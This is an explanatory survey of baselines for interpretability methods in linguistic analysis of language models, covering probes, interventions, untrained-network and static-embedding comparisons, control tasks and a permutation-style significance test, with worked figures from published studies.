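# Baselines for interpretability methods in the linguistic analysis of language models

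## What probes, interventions and baselines measure

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a language model between the input text and the prediction. In linguistic work, researchers ask whether a model's internal states carry information about grammar and word meaning, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, which word is the subject of a verb, or which sense "bank" has in a given sentence. They usually report the answer as a score, such as the accuracy of a small classifier. A baseline is the score that a simpler method, representation or model reaches on the same data. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether the first score is high or low. Belinkov (2021) illustrates this problem in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of one of the field's most common methods, with an imagined experiment that returns 87.8.

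### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are common words or pieces of less common ones. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes the process for Pythia-70M, a small open model built for research. The text "The man I saw yesterday" becomes five tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, here a list of 512 numbers, in a table of 50,304 entries. At this stage the vector for "man" is the same in every sentence.

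Pythia-70M then passes the five vectors through six layers. Each layer computes two updates for each token and adds both to that token's vector. One comes from attention, the only step that moves information between tokens. In Pythia, attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The other update comes from a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "yesterday" into a probability for every possible next token. "Is" should get a higher probability than "are" because the subject, "man", is singular.

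A hidden state, also called a representation or an activation, is the vector that a model computes for a token at a given layer. BERT, which much of the older work studies, also has hidden states, but it computes them using the words on both sides of a token, and it predicts masked words.

A language model receives text as token numbers, which don't show how words are spelled. In Pythia's vocabulary, "go" is number 564 and "goes" is number 4566, so the numbers don't show that the words are related. "Uphold" is one token, while "upholds" splits into "up" and "holds". A model therefore has to learn largely word by word which forms are singular and which are plural. A classifier with enough labelled examples can learn the same list of forms, which is much of the reason probing results are hard to interpret.

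### Minimal pairs

The simplest way to test a model's grammar ignores the hidden states altogether. Take two sentences that differ only in the feature under study:

- The author near the senators **is** good.
- The author near the senators **are** good.

One minimal pair contrasts "is" with "are" after "The author near the senators", where only "is" is grammatical. The model passes if it gives "is" the higher probability. A model that matched verbs to the nearest noun would fail, because the plural "senators" stands right before the verb. Random guessing would be correct on 50% of such pairs.

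Researchers call such a test a targeted syntactic evaluation. The pair comes from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), which adapted it from the SyntaxGym collection. A larger collection, BLiMP, covers 67 constructions in twelve categories, with pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". These tests measure only behaviour. A model can pass by tracking the subject or by exploiting a regularity the designers overlooked, and the score doesn't show where in the network the processing happens.

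### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a linguistic property from hidden states. To build one for noun number, a researcher runs the language model over many sentences, saves the hidden state of every noun at one layer, and labels each noun singular or plural. The language model stays frozen. The probe trains on most of the saved vectors and the researcher tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes

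p(singular) = σ(θ · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, θ is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. When the probe does well, researchers conclude that the hidden states contain the property in a form that a simple classifier can extract. Some go further and conclude that the model relies on it. Belinkov points out that the method does not license this second step: the probe and the model train separately, and nothing in the procedure connects what the probe finds to what the model predicts.

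An intervention tests whether a hidden state affects the model's output. The researcher changes the hidden state during a run, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and observes how the output changes. Arora and colleagues run the model on a base sentence, "The author near the senators", and a source sentence, "The authors near the senators". They pick a direction in the space of hidden states. In the hidden state at "author", they replace the value along that direction with the value from the source sentence and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. If this makes "are" more likely as the next word, the value along that direction affects the model's choice of verb. Methods differ in how they find the direction. One of them, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the direction to produce this effect.

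The size of the effect is the log odds-ratio. With p for the original probabilities and p′ for those after the intervention, it is

log [ p(is) / p(are) × p′(are) / p′(is) ]

For example:

- Before: p(is) = 0.40 and p(are) = 0.10, odds of 4 to 1 for "is".
- After: p′(is) = 0.10 and p′(are) = 0.20, odds of 2 to 1 for "are". The log odds-ratio is log(4 × 2) = log 8 ≈ 2.08.

If the intervention changes nothing, the two fractions cancel and the result is log 1 = 0. A negative value means the intervention pushed the model further towards "is".

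The measure can give a value of 2.08 even when the model still strongly prefers "is", for example when the odds in favor of "is" fall from 100:1 to 12.5:1. The measure also ignores the probability of every other word. In the example, the combined probability of the two verbs fell from a half to under a third, but this does not affect the score, so an intervention that damages the model's predictions in general can still score well. Partly for this reason, Solinsky and Pakhomov built a different measure, which covers 367 verb pairs and lowers the score of any intervention that changes how likely the model is to produce a verb at all.

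### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher probes one layer of a language model for noun number and tests the probe on 1,000 nouns, of which 600 are singular. The probe gets 960 right.

| Source of the prediction | Correct | Lead of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "singular" | 60% | 36 points |
| Looking up the word form in a list | 93% | 3 points |
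| Probe on an untrained model | 94% | 2 points |
| Probe on the trained model | 96% | |

The list records whether each word form was usually singular or plural in the probe's training data. It fails on words like "sheep" and on words it does not contain. The untrained model has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. It scores high because random weights give each word its own vector, from which a probe can learn the list, and because random attention mixes in traces of neighbouring words such as "these".

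If the researcher reports only the 96% in the first row, they will conclude that the layer strongly encodes grammatical number. The other two rows leave that score unchanged but weaken the conclusion. The second suggests that information about number comes mostly from the word form and that context adds 3 points. The third shows that almost all of the score was available before the model had learned anything from text.

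The last two percentage points may still be real. They cut the errors from 60 to 40 in 1,000 nouns, a reduction of a third. But if the two scores come from separate samples, the sampling error on the difference is about one percentage point, so repeating the experiment with other nouns could easily halve the gap or double it. A better experiment would use only nouns whose form doesn't show whether they are singular or plural, such as "sheep" in "the sheep are". The list does no better than guessing on those, so any accuracy above chance has to come from the rest of the sentence.

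### Four questions that need different baselines

The example raises four separate questions: whether the label can be guessed, whether it is already in the word form, whether the model learned it in training, and whether the model uses it. A baseline that answers one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

A classifier can score well above a majority guess by using only word counts. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, an early set of probing tasks for sentence vectors, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) included the task of predicting whether the main clause's subject is singular or plural. They balanced the classes, so a majority guess scores 50.0%, and let no subject noun occur in both the training and test data. A classifier that used only weighted counts of the words in the sentence still reached 68.9%. The nouns in a sentence tend to agree in number, and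 in 75.9% of the test sentences the subject's number was also the more common one in the sentence as a whole. The labels came from an automatic parser, whose accuracy was 88.0% in a manual check of 200 sentences. The useful range for a probe on this task is therefore about 19 points, from 68.9% to 88.0%, rather than the 50 that the majority baseline alone would suggest.

The useful baseline for word form is the model's own lookup table or a static word embedding, either of which gives each word form the same vector in every sentence. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) found that linear probes on BERT removed nearly all uncertainty about a noun's number at every layer, including the lookup table, where no context has entered yet. A near-perfect score for nouns at layer 8 is therefore no evidence that layer 8 processes number. When the verb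 is masked, the lookup vector at its position holds no information about number, but the amount rises through the layers until hardly any uncertainty remains around the middle of the network. That information must have come from elsewhere in the sentence, so this result, unlike the one for nouns, shows the network moving grammatical information between positions. The noun finding also extends beyond BERT, since Solinsky and Pakhomov located number in the lookup tables of Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

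The lookup table is itself a product of training, so a tie with it does not show that training contributed nothing. Measuring what training added requires running the same analysis on an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and obtained "significant" brain activity from a standard analysis. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT with random weights. A simple probe on its hidden states predicted the sentiment of sentences from film reviews better than chance, though no mechanism for sentiment can exist in such a network. Randomising all the weights is the coarsest form of this test. The paper also recommends resetting a single block of the network or using checkpoints from partway through training, and it stresses that each comparison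 answers a different question. None of them isolates what the probe learns from its own labelled examples, which is measured with a control task that has arbitrary labels.

However good the baselines, a probe score cannot show whether the model uses the information. *The Dead Salmons* counts it among the field's basic errors to show that a property is readable and then report that the network computes it. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model relies on it for its predictions and spurious if only the probe does. To tell the two apart, they erased number from BERT's hidden states and measured subject-verb agreement. At the position of the subject noun, erasing the number directions that a probe had found for nouns made agreement worse, while erasing those found for verbs did no harm. Similarly, Solinsky and Pakhomov report that Pythia-70M marks more features on plural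 nouns than affect the verb. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found that how well linear probes recover syntax does not predict how well models do on minimal pairs.

Interventions can mislead as well. Solinsky and Pakhomov used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites hidden states as a few active features out of many, to study Pythia-70M. They found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they switched it on after phrases like "The man that the dog sees". This suggested that the feature helps link "man" to its verb. But when they recorded the feature without intervening, it tracked the grammatical number of "dog". They concluded that the model does not use it for this long-distance agreement. Switching a feature on shows how it can affect the output, but finding out what it normally does also requires checking when the model activates it.

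### What 337 papers report about syntax

The choice of comparison affects how one reads the literature as a whole. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) systematically reviews 337 papers, published up to July 2025, on what transformers, the architecture of BERT, Pythia and nearly all current language models, know about syntax. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Of the 140 mechanistic papers, which examine internal components such as layers, neurons or attention, 79% reported clear supporting evidence. The two groups overlap because many mechanistic papers also use probes. Only 19% of the studies used interventions.

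These percentages count outcomes as the original papers reported them. The 85% includes as successes both probes that beat the majority label and probes that beat an untrained model, although these comparisons test different things. Fewer than one study in five used interventions, so most of the literature does not show whether the models use what the researchers found.

Graichen and colleagues caution that positive findings are more likely to be published, which may partly explain the high success rate of probing. They still conclude that transformers encode a non-trivial amount of syntactic knowledge. That conclusion is sound, largely because it does not rest on probes. On BLiMP, the models in the review average 72% against a chance level of 50%, and the best of them match or exceed human accuracy in 7 of 11 categories. But the evidence is narrow for so many papers, since BERT and its variants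 supply 58% of the results and 69% of the papers test only English.

The inference from "models know some syntax" to claims about particular constructions is weak. Models' median accuracy on minimal pairs is above 85% for every type of agreement but below 75% for binding (which noun a word like "himself" can refer to) and for quantifiers. Probing studies, by contrast, report success at similar rates across constructions. Graichen and colleagues see this mismatch as further support for the view that probing success alone is not a reliable measure of how good a model's syntactic representations are or whether the model uses them.

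## Trained models against untrained models and static embeddings

A researcher can train the same probe on inputs other than the hidden states of a trained model. Each alternative lacks something that the trained model has, so the gap between the two scores estimates how much the missing part contributes. The usual alternatives, roughly from weakest to strongest, are these:

| Baseline | What the prediction can draw on | What a higher score for the trained model shows |
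|---|---|---|
| Majority label | How common each label is | The hidden states carry some information about the label |
| Most frequent tag per word | A memorised list of word forms | The score reflects more than that list |
| Static word embedding | Word forms and similarities between them | Context helps, or the model has better word vectors |
| The model's own input layer | The model's word vectors, in some models with positions | The later layers add something |
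| Untrained model | Words, word order and neighbours, mixed at random | Training made the property easier to read |

Static word embeddings such as GloVe and fastText do better than a word list on words missing from the probe's training data, because words that occur in similar texts get similar vectors. A probe trained on "cats" and "dogs" can then label "hamsters" correctly. The model's input layer was trained in the same run as its later layers, so comparing a hidden state with the input layer isolates what the later layers add.

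The choice of static embedding can change a conclusion. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) ran the same probes on several models, including ELMo, an early language model, and CoVe, the encoder of a translation system. Probes were scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels found. Averaged over all tasks, ELMo reached 84.4 and CoVe 78.1, while probes on the word vectors alone reached 75.4 for ELMo and 69.1 for the GloVe vectors that CoVe builds on. ELMo's lead is 6.3 points in both comparisons, so it was already present in full without context. The full-model scores alone would seem to favour language modelling as a source of linguistic information. ELMo builds its word vectors from letters, which probably helps with endings such as "-ed".

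### The amount of probe training data

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained and untrained LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and were standard before transformers. They trained probes on two tasks using Wall Street Journal text. In part-of-speech tagging, the probe chooses among 45 tags, such as "past-tense verb". In supertagging, it chooses among 1,327 tags that also specify what a word combines with. For example, the tag for a transitive verb means roughly "needs an object on the right and a subject on the left". They also repeated both tasks with 10% and 1% of the probe's training sentences.

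| Task and share of probe data | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags, 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

The trained LSTM in the table is a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The LSTM figures are for the better of two layers.

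When the probes are trained on all the data, the untrained network's score is 56% of the way from the word list's to the trained model's for parts of speech, and 64% of the way for supertags. With 1% of the data, the untrained network scores below the word list, while the trained model loses only 2 points on one task and 9 on the other. Comparing them only at full data would have greatly understated the importance of training.

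Zhang and Bowman suspected that random weights preserve the identity of neighbouring words, and that a probe with enough examples memorises which word combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to predict the word a fixed number of positions away, from a set of about 1,000 words. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any trained network. Training had made neighbouring words harder to recover but grammatical categories easier to recover, so the trained model's higher tagging scores cannot come from better access to neighbouring words.

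The untrained network needs access to the same context as the trained one. A trained left-to-right language model reached 84.9% on supertags, slightly less than the untrained network's 85.4%, because the untrained network also had access to the words on the right. The gap therefore doesn't show that training failed. Layers can also differ without training: in the untrained LSTMs, part-of-speech accuracy was about 94% in the first layer and 90% in the second. Earlier work on translation models had also found the first layer better, and Zhang and Bowman's result suggests that this pattern comes at least partly from the architecture.

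### Neighbouring words as a baseline

Tenney and colleagues designed edge probing to show what each hidden state encodes about the rest of the sentence. Each example marks one or two spans of text, and the probe receives only the hidden states within them. For example, given the hidden states for "Atmosphere" and "fun" from "Atmosphere is always fun", the probe must predict that "Atmosphere" is the subject of "fun". It can get information about "is always" only through those hidden states.

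ELMo's layers above the input raised the F1 score from 80.4 to 93.9 for grammatical relations and from 69.1 to 84.6 for phrase types. They added little on more semantic tasks. The score rose from 82.1 to 83.1 on questions about participants in an event, such as whether they were aware of it, and went from 54.3 to 53.5 on difficult pronouns, which is within the margin of error. One exception was naming the relation between two things, which improved by 22 points, but telling the probe which words the sentence contained captured more than 70% of that gain. Tenney and colleagues concluded that the models encode syntax more than meaning. That conclusion depends on subtracting what the words alone provide, because the raw scores for event participants (83.1) and phrase types (84.6) are close.

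They also tried two stronger baselines. One kept ELMo's trained input layer and replaced all weights above it with random ones. It achieved less than 30% of ELMo's gain over the input layer. The other gave the probe the input vectors of the neighbouring words, through a small network trained together with the probe. One neighbour on each side gave 72% of the gain, and two on each side gave 79%. For phrase types, two neighbours on each side matched ELMo.

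An untrained model is therefore not always the strongest baseline. The small network can learn which neighbours matter for the task, whereas random weights mix them in regardless of the task. A model can beat its untrained counterpart by a wide margin and still encode little more than information about adjacent words. Pairs of distant words provide better evidence for ELMo. Its score on grammatical relations was only 7 points lower for words eight tokens apart than for adjacent words, while the scores of both baselines fell quickly with distance.

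### The structural probe for parse trees

Tagging deals with one word at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether hidden states contain the structure of a whole sentence. They used dependency trees, in which every word except one attaches to the word it depends on. In "The author near the senators smiled", the tree has five edges:

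- the first "the" with "author"
- "author" with "smiled"
- "near" with "author"
- "senators" with "near"
- the second "the" with "senators"

The distance between two words in the tree is the number of edges on the path between them. "Author" and "smiled" are at distance 1, although three words separate them in the sentence. "Senators" and "smiled" are adjacent in the sentence but at distance 3 in the tree.

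The structural probe learns a matrix B that transforms the hidden states so that squared distances between them match distances in the tree:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of two words. Training adjusts B to minimise the average gap between d and the true tree distance over all pairs of words in the training sentences. For a new sentence, the researcher computes d for every pair of words and connects the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of correct edges in that tree, ignoring which word depends on which and what the relation is.

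Linking each word to the next would recover three of the five edges in the example, a UUAS of 60%. Across Hewitt and Manning's test sentences, this rule scores 48.9%. A second structural probe predicts each word's depth in the tree, and the shallowest word should be the root, usually the main verb.

| Representation | UUAS | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
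| ELMo input layer | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Distance-weighted average of ELMo input vectors | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| Random LSTM layer on top of ELMo's input layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Word order alone yields almost half of the edges but hardly ever the root. ELMo's word vectors do better on the root and worse on the edges, since a word's form often reveals that it is a verb but not which word it attaches to. A study that reported only one of these baselines could make its result on the edges or the root look much better than it is.

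For ELMo, the fairest comparison is the random LSTM layer, which has the same size and the same input. Training adds 17 points to ELMo's UUAS, whereas ELMo beats the word-order rule by 28 points. Hewitt and Manning also looked at the trees from the random layer and found mostly simple departures from a chain of neighbours. Together, these results are good evidence that training produced tree structure in ELMo. The evidence for BERT is slightly less clear because they did not test an untrained BERT. Its 23-point lead over the random LSTM combines the effects of training, architecture and different word vectors.

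Later work shows which edges structural probes recover best. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), probe accuracy depended mainly on how far apart two words were and how deep they lay in the tree, and hardly at all on how predictable the words were. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, computed the score separately for each grammatical relation in five models, from BERT-base to GPT-J-6B. Accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was seen", scored near the top, while links between a main clause and an adverbial clause, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", scored near the bottom. A word-order rule also gets short edges right, so an average over all edges gives most weight to the cases where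 trained models and baselines differ least. Reporting scores by distance for both trained models and baselines would be more informative.

Vigneaux and colleagues added a control intermediate between a trained and an untrained model, a version of RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) pretrained on sentences whose words had been shuffled. Such a model can learn which words occur together but not how English orders them. None of the paper's findings about relations and distance held for this model, so word co-occurrence alone is unlikely to produce them.

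UUAS values from different studies are not directly comparable. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports peak values of 56% to 67% for 13 structural probes, close to the 59.8% of Hewitt and Manning's random layer, but it used a different corpus with different annotation rules, on which the baselines may also score differently. Its argument does not depend on how high the scores are overall, because it compares conditions within the same probe.

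### Sentences with invented words

A probe can also use word meaning as a shortcut. If it has learned that "dog" tends to be the subject of "barks", it can link the two without having learned a general way to identify subjects. To remove this cue, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested how well they parsed sentences whose nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs had been replaced with invented English-looking words. "The dog chased the cats" might become "The prunt glabbed the smorks". Function words, endings and the parse tree stay the same.

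"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax? Experiments with Jabberwocky Probing" tested the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa with the structural probe and a perceptron probe, which uses the same kind of distance but is trained directly to predict the correct tree. When invented words replaced real ones, the perceptron probe's undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) fell by an average of 15.4 points. BERT still beat the strongest simple baseline, fastText vectors with added position information, by 20.4 points on the invented words.

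For the structural probe, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. Their baseline was the most common tree for each sentence length, which uses no words and so scores the same on both test sets. When the words were changed, BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 scored by linking each word to the next. All three models' scores fell, but only the comparison with a baseline shows how little of the lead remained in some cases.

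The drop has more than one possible cause. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell stress that the probes were trained on ordinary sentences and so may have learned to rely on meaning, even if the models also represent grammar without it. Training the probes on invented words would settle this, but the available list yielded only 1,361 word types, too few for a training set. The drop may also have come partly from giving the probe only the first token's hidden state when a model split a word into several tokens. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so that hidden state cannot reflect an ending such as "-ed" in a later token, and invented words are especially likely to be split. GPT-2's poor result is therefore weak evidence that it fails to represent grammar. These doubts do not undermine the result for BERT with the perceptron probe, which kept a large lead without familiar content words.

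### A significance test with 100 random networks

Random networks differ from one another, so a comparison with one of them can come out high or low by luck. Li and Tong (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that an untrained transformer strongly prefers certain tokens whatever the input, and that the preferred tokens depend on the random seed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes a significance test with many random networks. The researcher draws B sets of random weights for the same architecture, trains a new probe on each network, and counts how many of them score at least as high as the trained model:

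p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With B = 100 random networks, a trained model that beats all of them gets p = 1/101 ≈ 0.0099. If four random networks match or beat it, p = 5/101 ≈ 0.0495, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If five do, p ≈ 0.059 and the result is not significant. Adding 1 to both counts keeps p above zero and the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold. The test is valid for any B, and a trained model that beats all of 20 random networks gets p ≈ 0.048, so limited compute is rarely a good reason to omit the test. The test also works for other methods that yield a score, including interventions and sparse autoencoders.

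The paper first applies the test to the sentiment of film reviews. For each layer of BERT-base, a linear probe received the average of all hidden states in a sentence and predicted whether the sentence was positive or negative. The data were 1,000 sentences, with each tenth serving in turn as the test set. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the 100 random networks.

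A likely reason is that sentiment depends heavily on individual words. Averaging the random networks' hidden states preserves a rough record of which words occurred, and a probe can learn from its labelled examples which words are positive. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its lead over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made that lead significant.

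For parts of speech, the probes were trained and tested on 500 sentences from a news corpus. Only the middle layers of BERT scored significantly above the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than in the comparison with the majority label. Most words have one usual tag, which a probe can learn from random layers too. The trained model can therefore outperform random networks only on words such as "run" or "light", whose tag depends on context, and its middle layers seem to make that distinction easiest to read. The paper notes that the other layers do contain part-of-speech information, but their gain over random layers was not significant.

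A researcher who tests twelve layers at a threshold of 0.05 should expect 0.6 false positives on average even if training had no effect. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by twelve, which gives about 0.0042. A p-value that low requires at least 239 random networks, so 100 are not enough. To find out whether a result would hold for other sentences, the researcher also has to resample the data, because the random networks differ in their weights but are all tested on the same sentences.

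### Is an untrained network too strong a comparison?

An untrained network preserves the words of a sentence and their order, which determine its grammar, so one could object that the test is unfair. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that a left-to-right transformer with random weights gives different prompts different hidden states at the last token, with probability 1. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a similar result for every layer. In principle, then, a powerful enough probe with unlimited data could parse a sentence as well from untrained hidden states as from trained ones.

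But the same reasoning applies to trained models, whose hidden states cannot contain more information about a sentence than the sentence itself. Training can only make a property easier to extract for a probe with limited power and limited data. Whether an untrained network is a fair baseline therefore depends on the claim. It is too strong a baseline for "this layer contains information about parts of speech", which can be true of both trained and untrained networks. It is the right baseline for "the model learned to represent parts of speech", because a property that is just as easy to extract from an untrained network gives no evidence of learning.

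The objection does apply when a study reports a tie at a single data size. On parts of speech, Zhang and Bowman's networks scored within 3 points of each other with all the probe training data, but 20 points apart with 1% of it. Two networks can reach the same score in different ways, one using memorised word combinations and the other using grammatical categories. Smaller probe training sets and test words absent from the training set help to distinguish the two.

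An untrained network can also be too weak a baseline. Li and Tong found that its hidden states contract towards a common direction, which leaves the differences between sentences small compared with what they share. The differences are still there, but a probe that penalises large weights may miss them. Rescaling both networks' hidden states before training the probe reduces the risk that the trained model scores higher only because its hidden states are more spread out.

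### Which weights to randomise

Comparing a trained model with a copy whose weights are all randomised, including the embedding table, shows whether training contributed to the result. It does not show which part of the model is responsible, since good word vectors alone could produce the whole difference. Keeping the trained embedding table and randomising only the layers above it tests what those layers learned to do with context. Tenney and colleagues did this with ELMo, as did Hewitt and Manning with their random layer.

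An experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why this second design also needs the input layer as a baseline. Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. R² was about 0.45 for the trained lookup table alone and about 0.38 after its vectors had passed through random layers. A trained model that scored 0.42, for example, would beat the random layers but still do worse than its own input. Part-of-speech accuracy also fell in Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs, from about 79% at the input to 74.5% one layer up, with 1% of the probe data.

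Other choices answer narrower questions:

- **Randomising one layer** and leaving the rest trained tests what that layer contributes.
- **Using checkpoints** from partway through training shows when the property became easy to read.
- **Shuffling the labels** tests whether the probe beats chance on this dataset. It says nothing about training, because an untrained network can pass as well.
- **Rotating the hidden states** at random leaves all distances between them unchanged. A linear probe can undo the rotation, so its score should barely move. Rotation is useful for claims about single neurons, which it scrambles.

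"Random weights" can mean different baselines. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) keeps the trained input vectors and the final normalisation step, and draws the weights in between from a normal distribution with an adjustable spread (0.02 is the common default). In one version, the scaling factors of the normalisation steps inside the layers stay at 1, while in the other they are random too. At a spread of 0.02, the random factors are typically about fifty times smaller than 1, so they shrink the input to each layer's computations about fiftyfold. The layers then probably add very little, and the hidden states stay close to the input vectors. A probe on such a network would mostly repeat the input-layer baseline, so a study that compares trained with random weights should report how it drew the random ones.

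## Separating what the probe learns from what the representation holds

Part of a probe's score can come from its labelled training examples, and a comparison with an untrained network does not show how much. In the standard tagging experiment on Wall Street Journal text, the probe trains on about 950,000 labelled examples, enough to learn the usual tag of nearly every common word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this contribution by replacing the labels with arbitrary ones while keeping the language model and the probe the same.

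### How a control task works

The method depends on the difference between word types and word tokens. The phrase "a cat and a dog" has five tokens but four types, because "a" occurs twice. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang built the control task in four steps:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type, with common tags coming up more often.
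3. Label every token with the random tag of its type, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same hidden states with these labels, and test it on other sentences labelled from the same list.

If "run" happens to draw the tag "adverb", it counts as an adverb in both "a run" and "they run". Grammar is no help in predicting such labels. A probe can do well only by identifying the word from its hidden state and remembering the tag that goes with it. The measure is

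selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

Test words that never occur in the training sentences limit control accuracy, because their tags are random and a probe can't learn them from the training data. If 97% of test tokens are words that occur in training, and guessing is right 10% of the time on the rest, the best possible control accuracy is 97.3%.

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task, for dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. They randomly assign each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

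### Linear and larger probes

The first experiments used ELMo's first layer above the input. For tags, Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with neural networks that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For edges, the simplest probe was bilinear, meaning it scored a pair of words by combining their hidden states through a single matrix.

| Task and probe | Linguistic task | Control task | Selectivity |
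|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Tags, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Tags, one hidden layer of only 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Edges, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Edges, two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

On tags, replacing the linear probe with a neural one raised real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6 points, so nearly all the extra capacity was for memorising. Cutting the neural probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered real accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Smaller training sets and a penalty on large weights could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

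Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, not that it did, so the probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence about the model. A simpler probe is not always better. On dependency edge prediction, the neural probes were 3 to 5 points more accurate than the bilinear one, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntactic trees.

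### Which ELMo layer represents parts of speech better?

Several earlier studies had found that part-of-speech probes do slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with selectivity and added an untrained LSTM layer that ran on ELMo's trained word vectors. These are the results for the linear probe, with control accuracy worked out from the other two columns:

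| Hidden states | Tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes for parts of speech are about as accurate on layer 2 as on the untrained layer. With one hidden layer, the probe scores 97.0% on layer 2 and 97.1% on the untrained layer. Layer 2 may still have learned something about parts of speech, because words are much harder to identify from it than from the untrained layer. A probe on layer 2 therefore has less opportunity to use a memorised list of words and their parts of speech, and it probably reaches the same accuracy by using something closer to a grammatical category.

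The ranking of the two trained layers is less certain. Layer 2's selectivity is 5.4 points higher than layer 1's, although its accuracy on real tags is 0.6 points lower. Its lead comes entirely from its control accuracy, which is 6.0 points lower because words are harder to identify from layer 2. A layer could gain selectivity this way by losing information about words, without representing grammar any better. Hewitt and Liang left open which layer is better, and two later methods gave an answer.

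### Objections to random word labels

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to this one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it a single tag, which removes the part of tagging that requires context. A lookup table with no trained weights can then solve the task as well as any method can, by returning the tag seen in training and guessing the most frequent tag for new words.

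They also objected to choosing probes by selectivity, because this favours probes that are bad at memorising, and knowing a language involves a good deal of memorising, including which words are nouns. This is a fair objection to selectivity as the goal of probe design. It is a weaker objection to the control task as a measurement, because the task is meant to isolate memorising and does not need to resemble real tagging.

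The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that neural probes often labelled singular names ending in "-s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspected that the larger probe was combining cues that the model represents separately. Pimentel and colleagues replied that larger probes make fewer errors overall and so are less likely to misrepresent the model. The probes' accuracy on part-of-speech tags differed by 0.1 points, too little to support either side.

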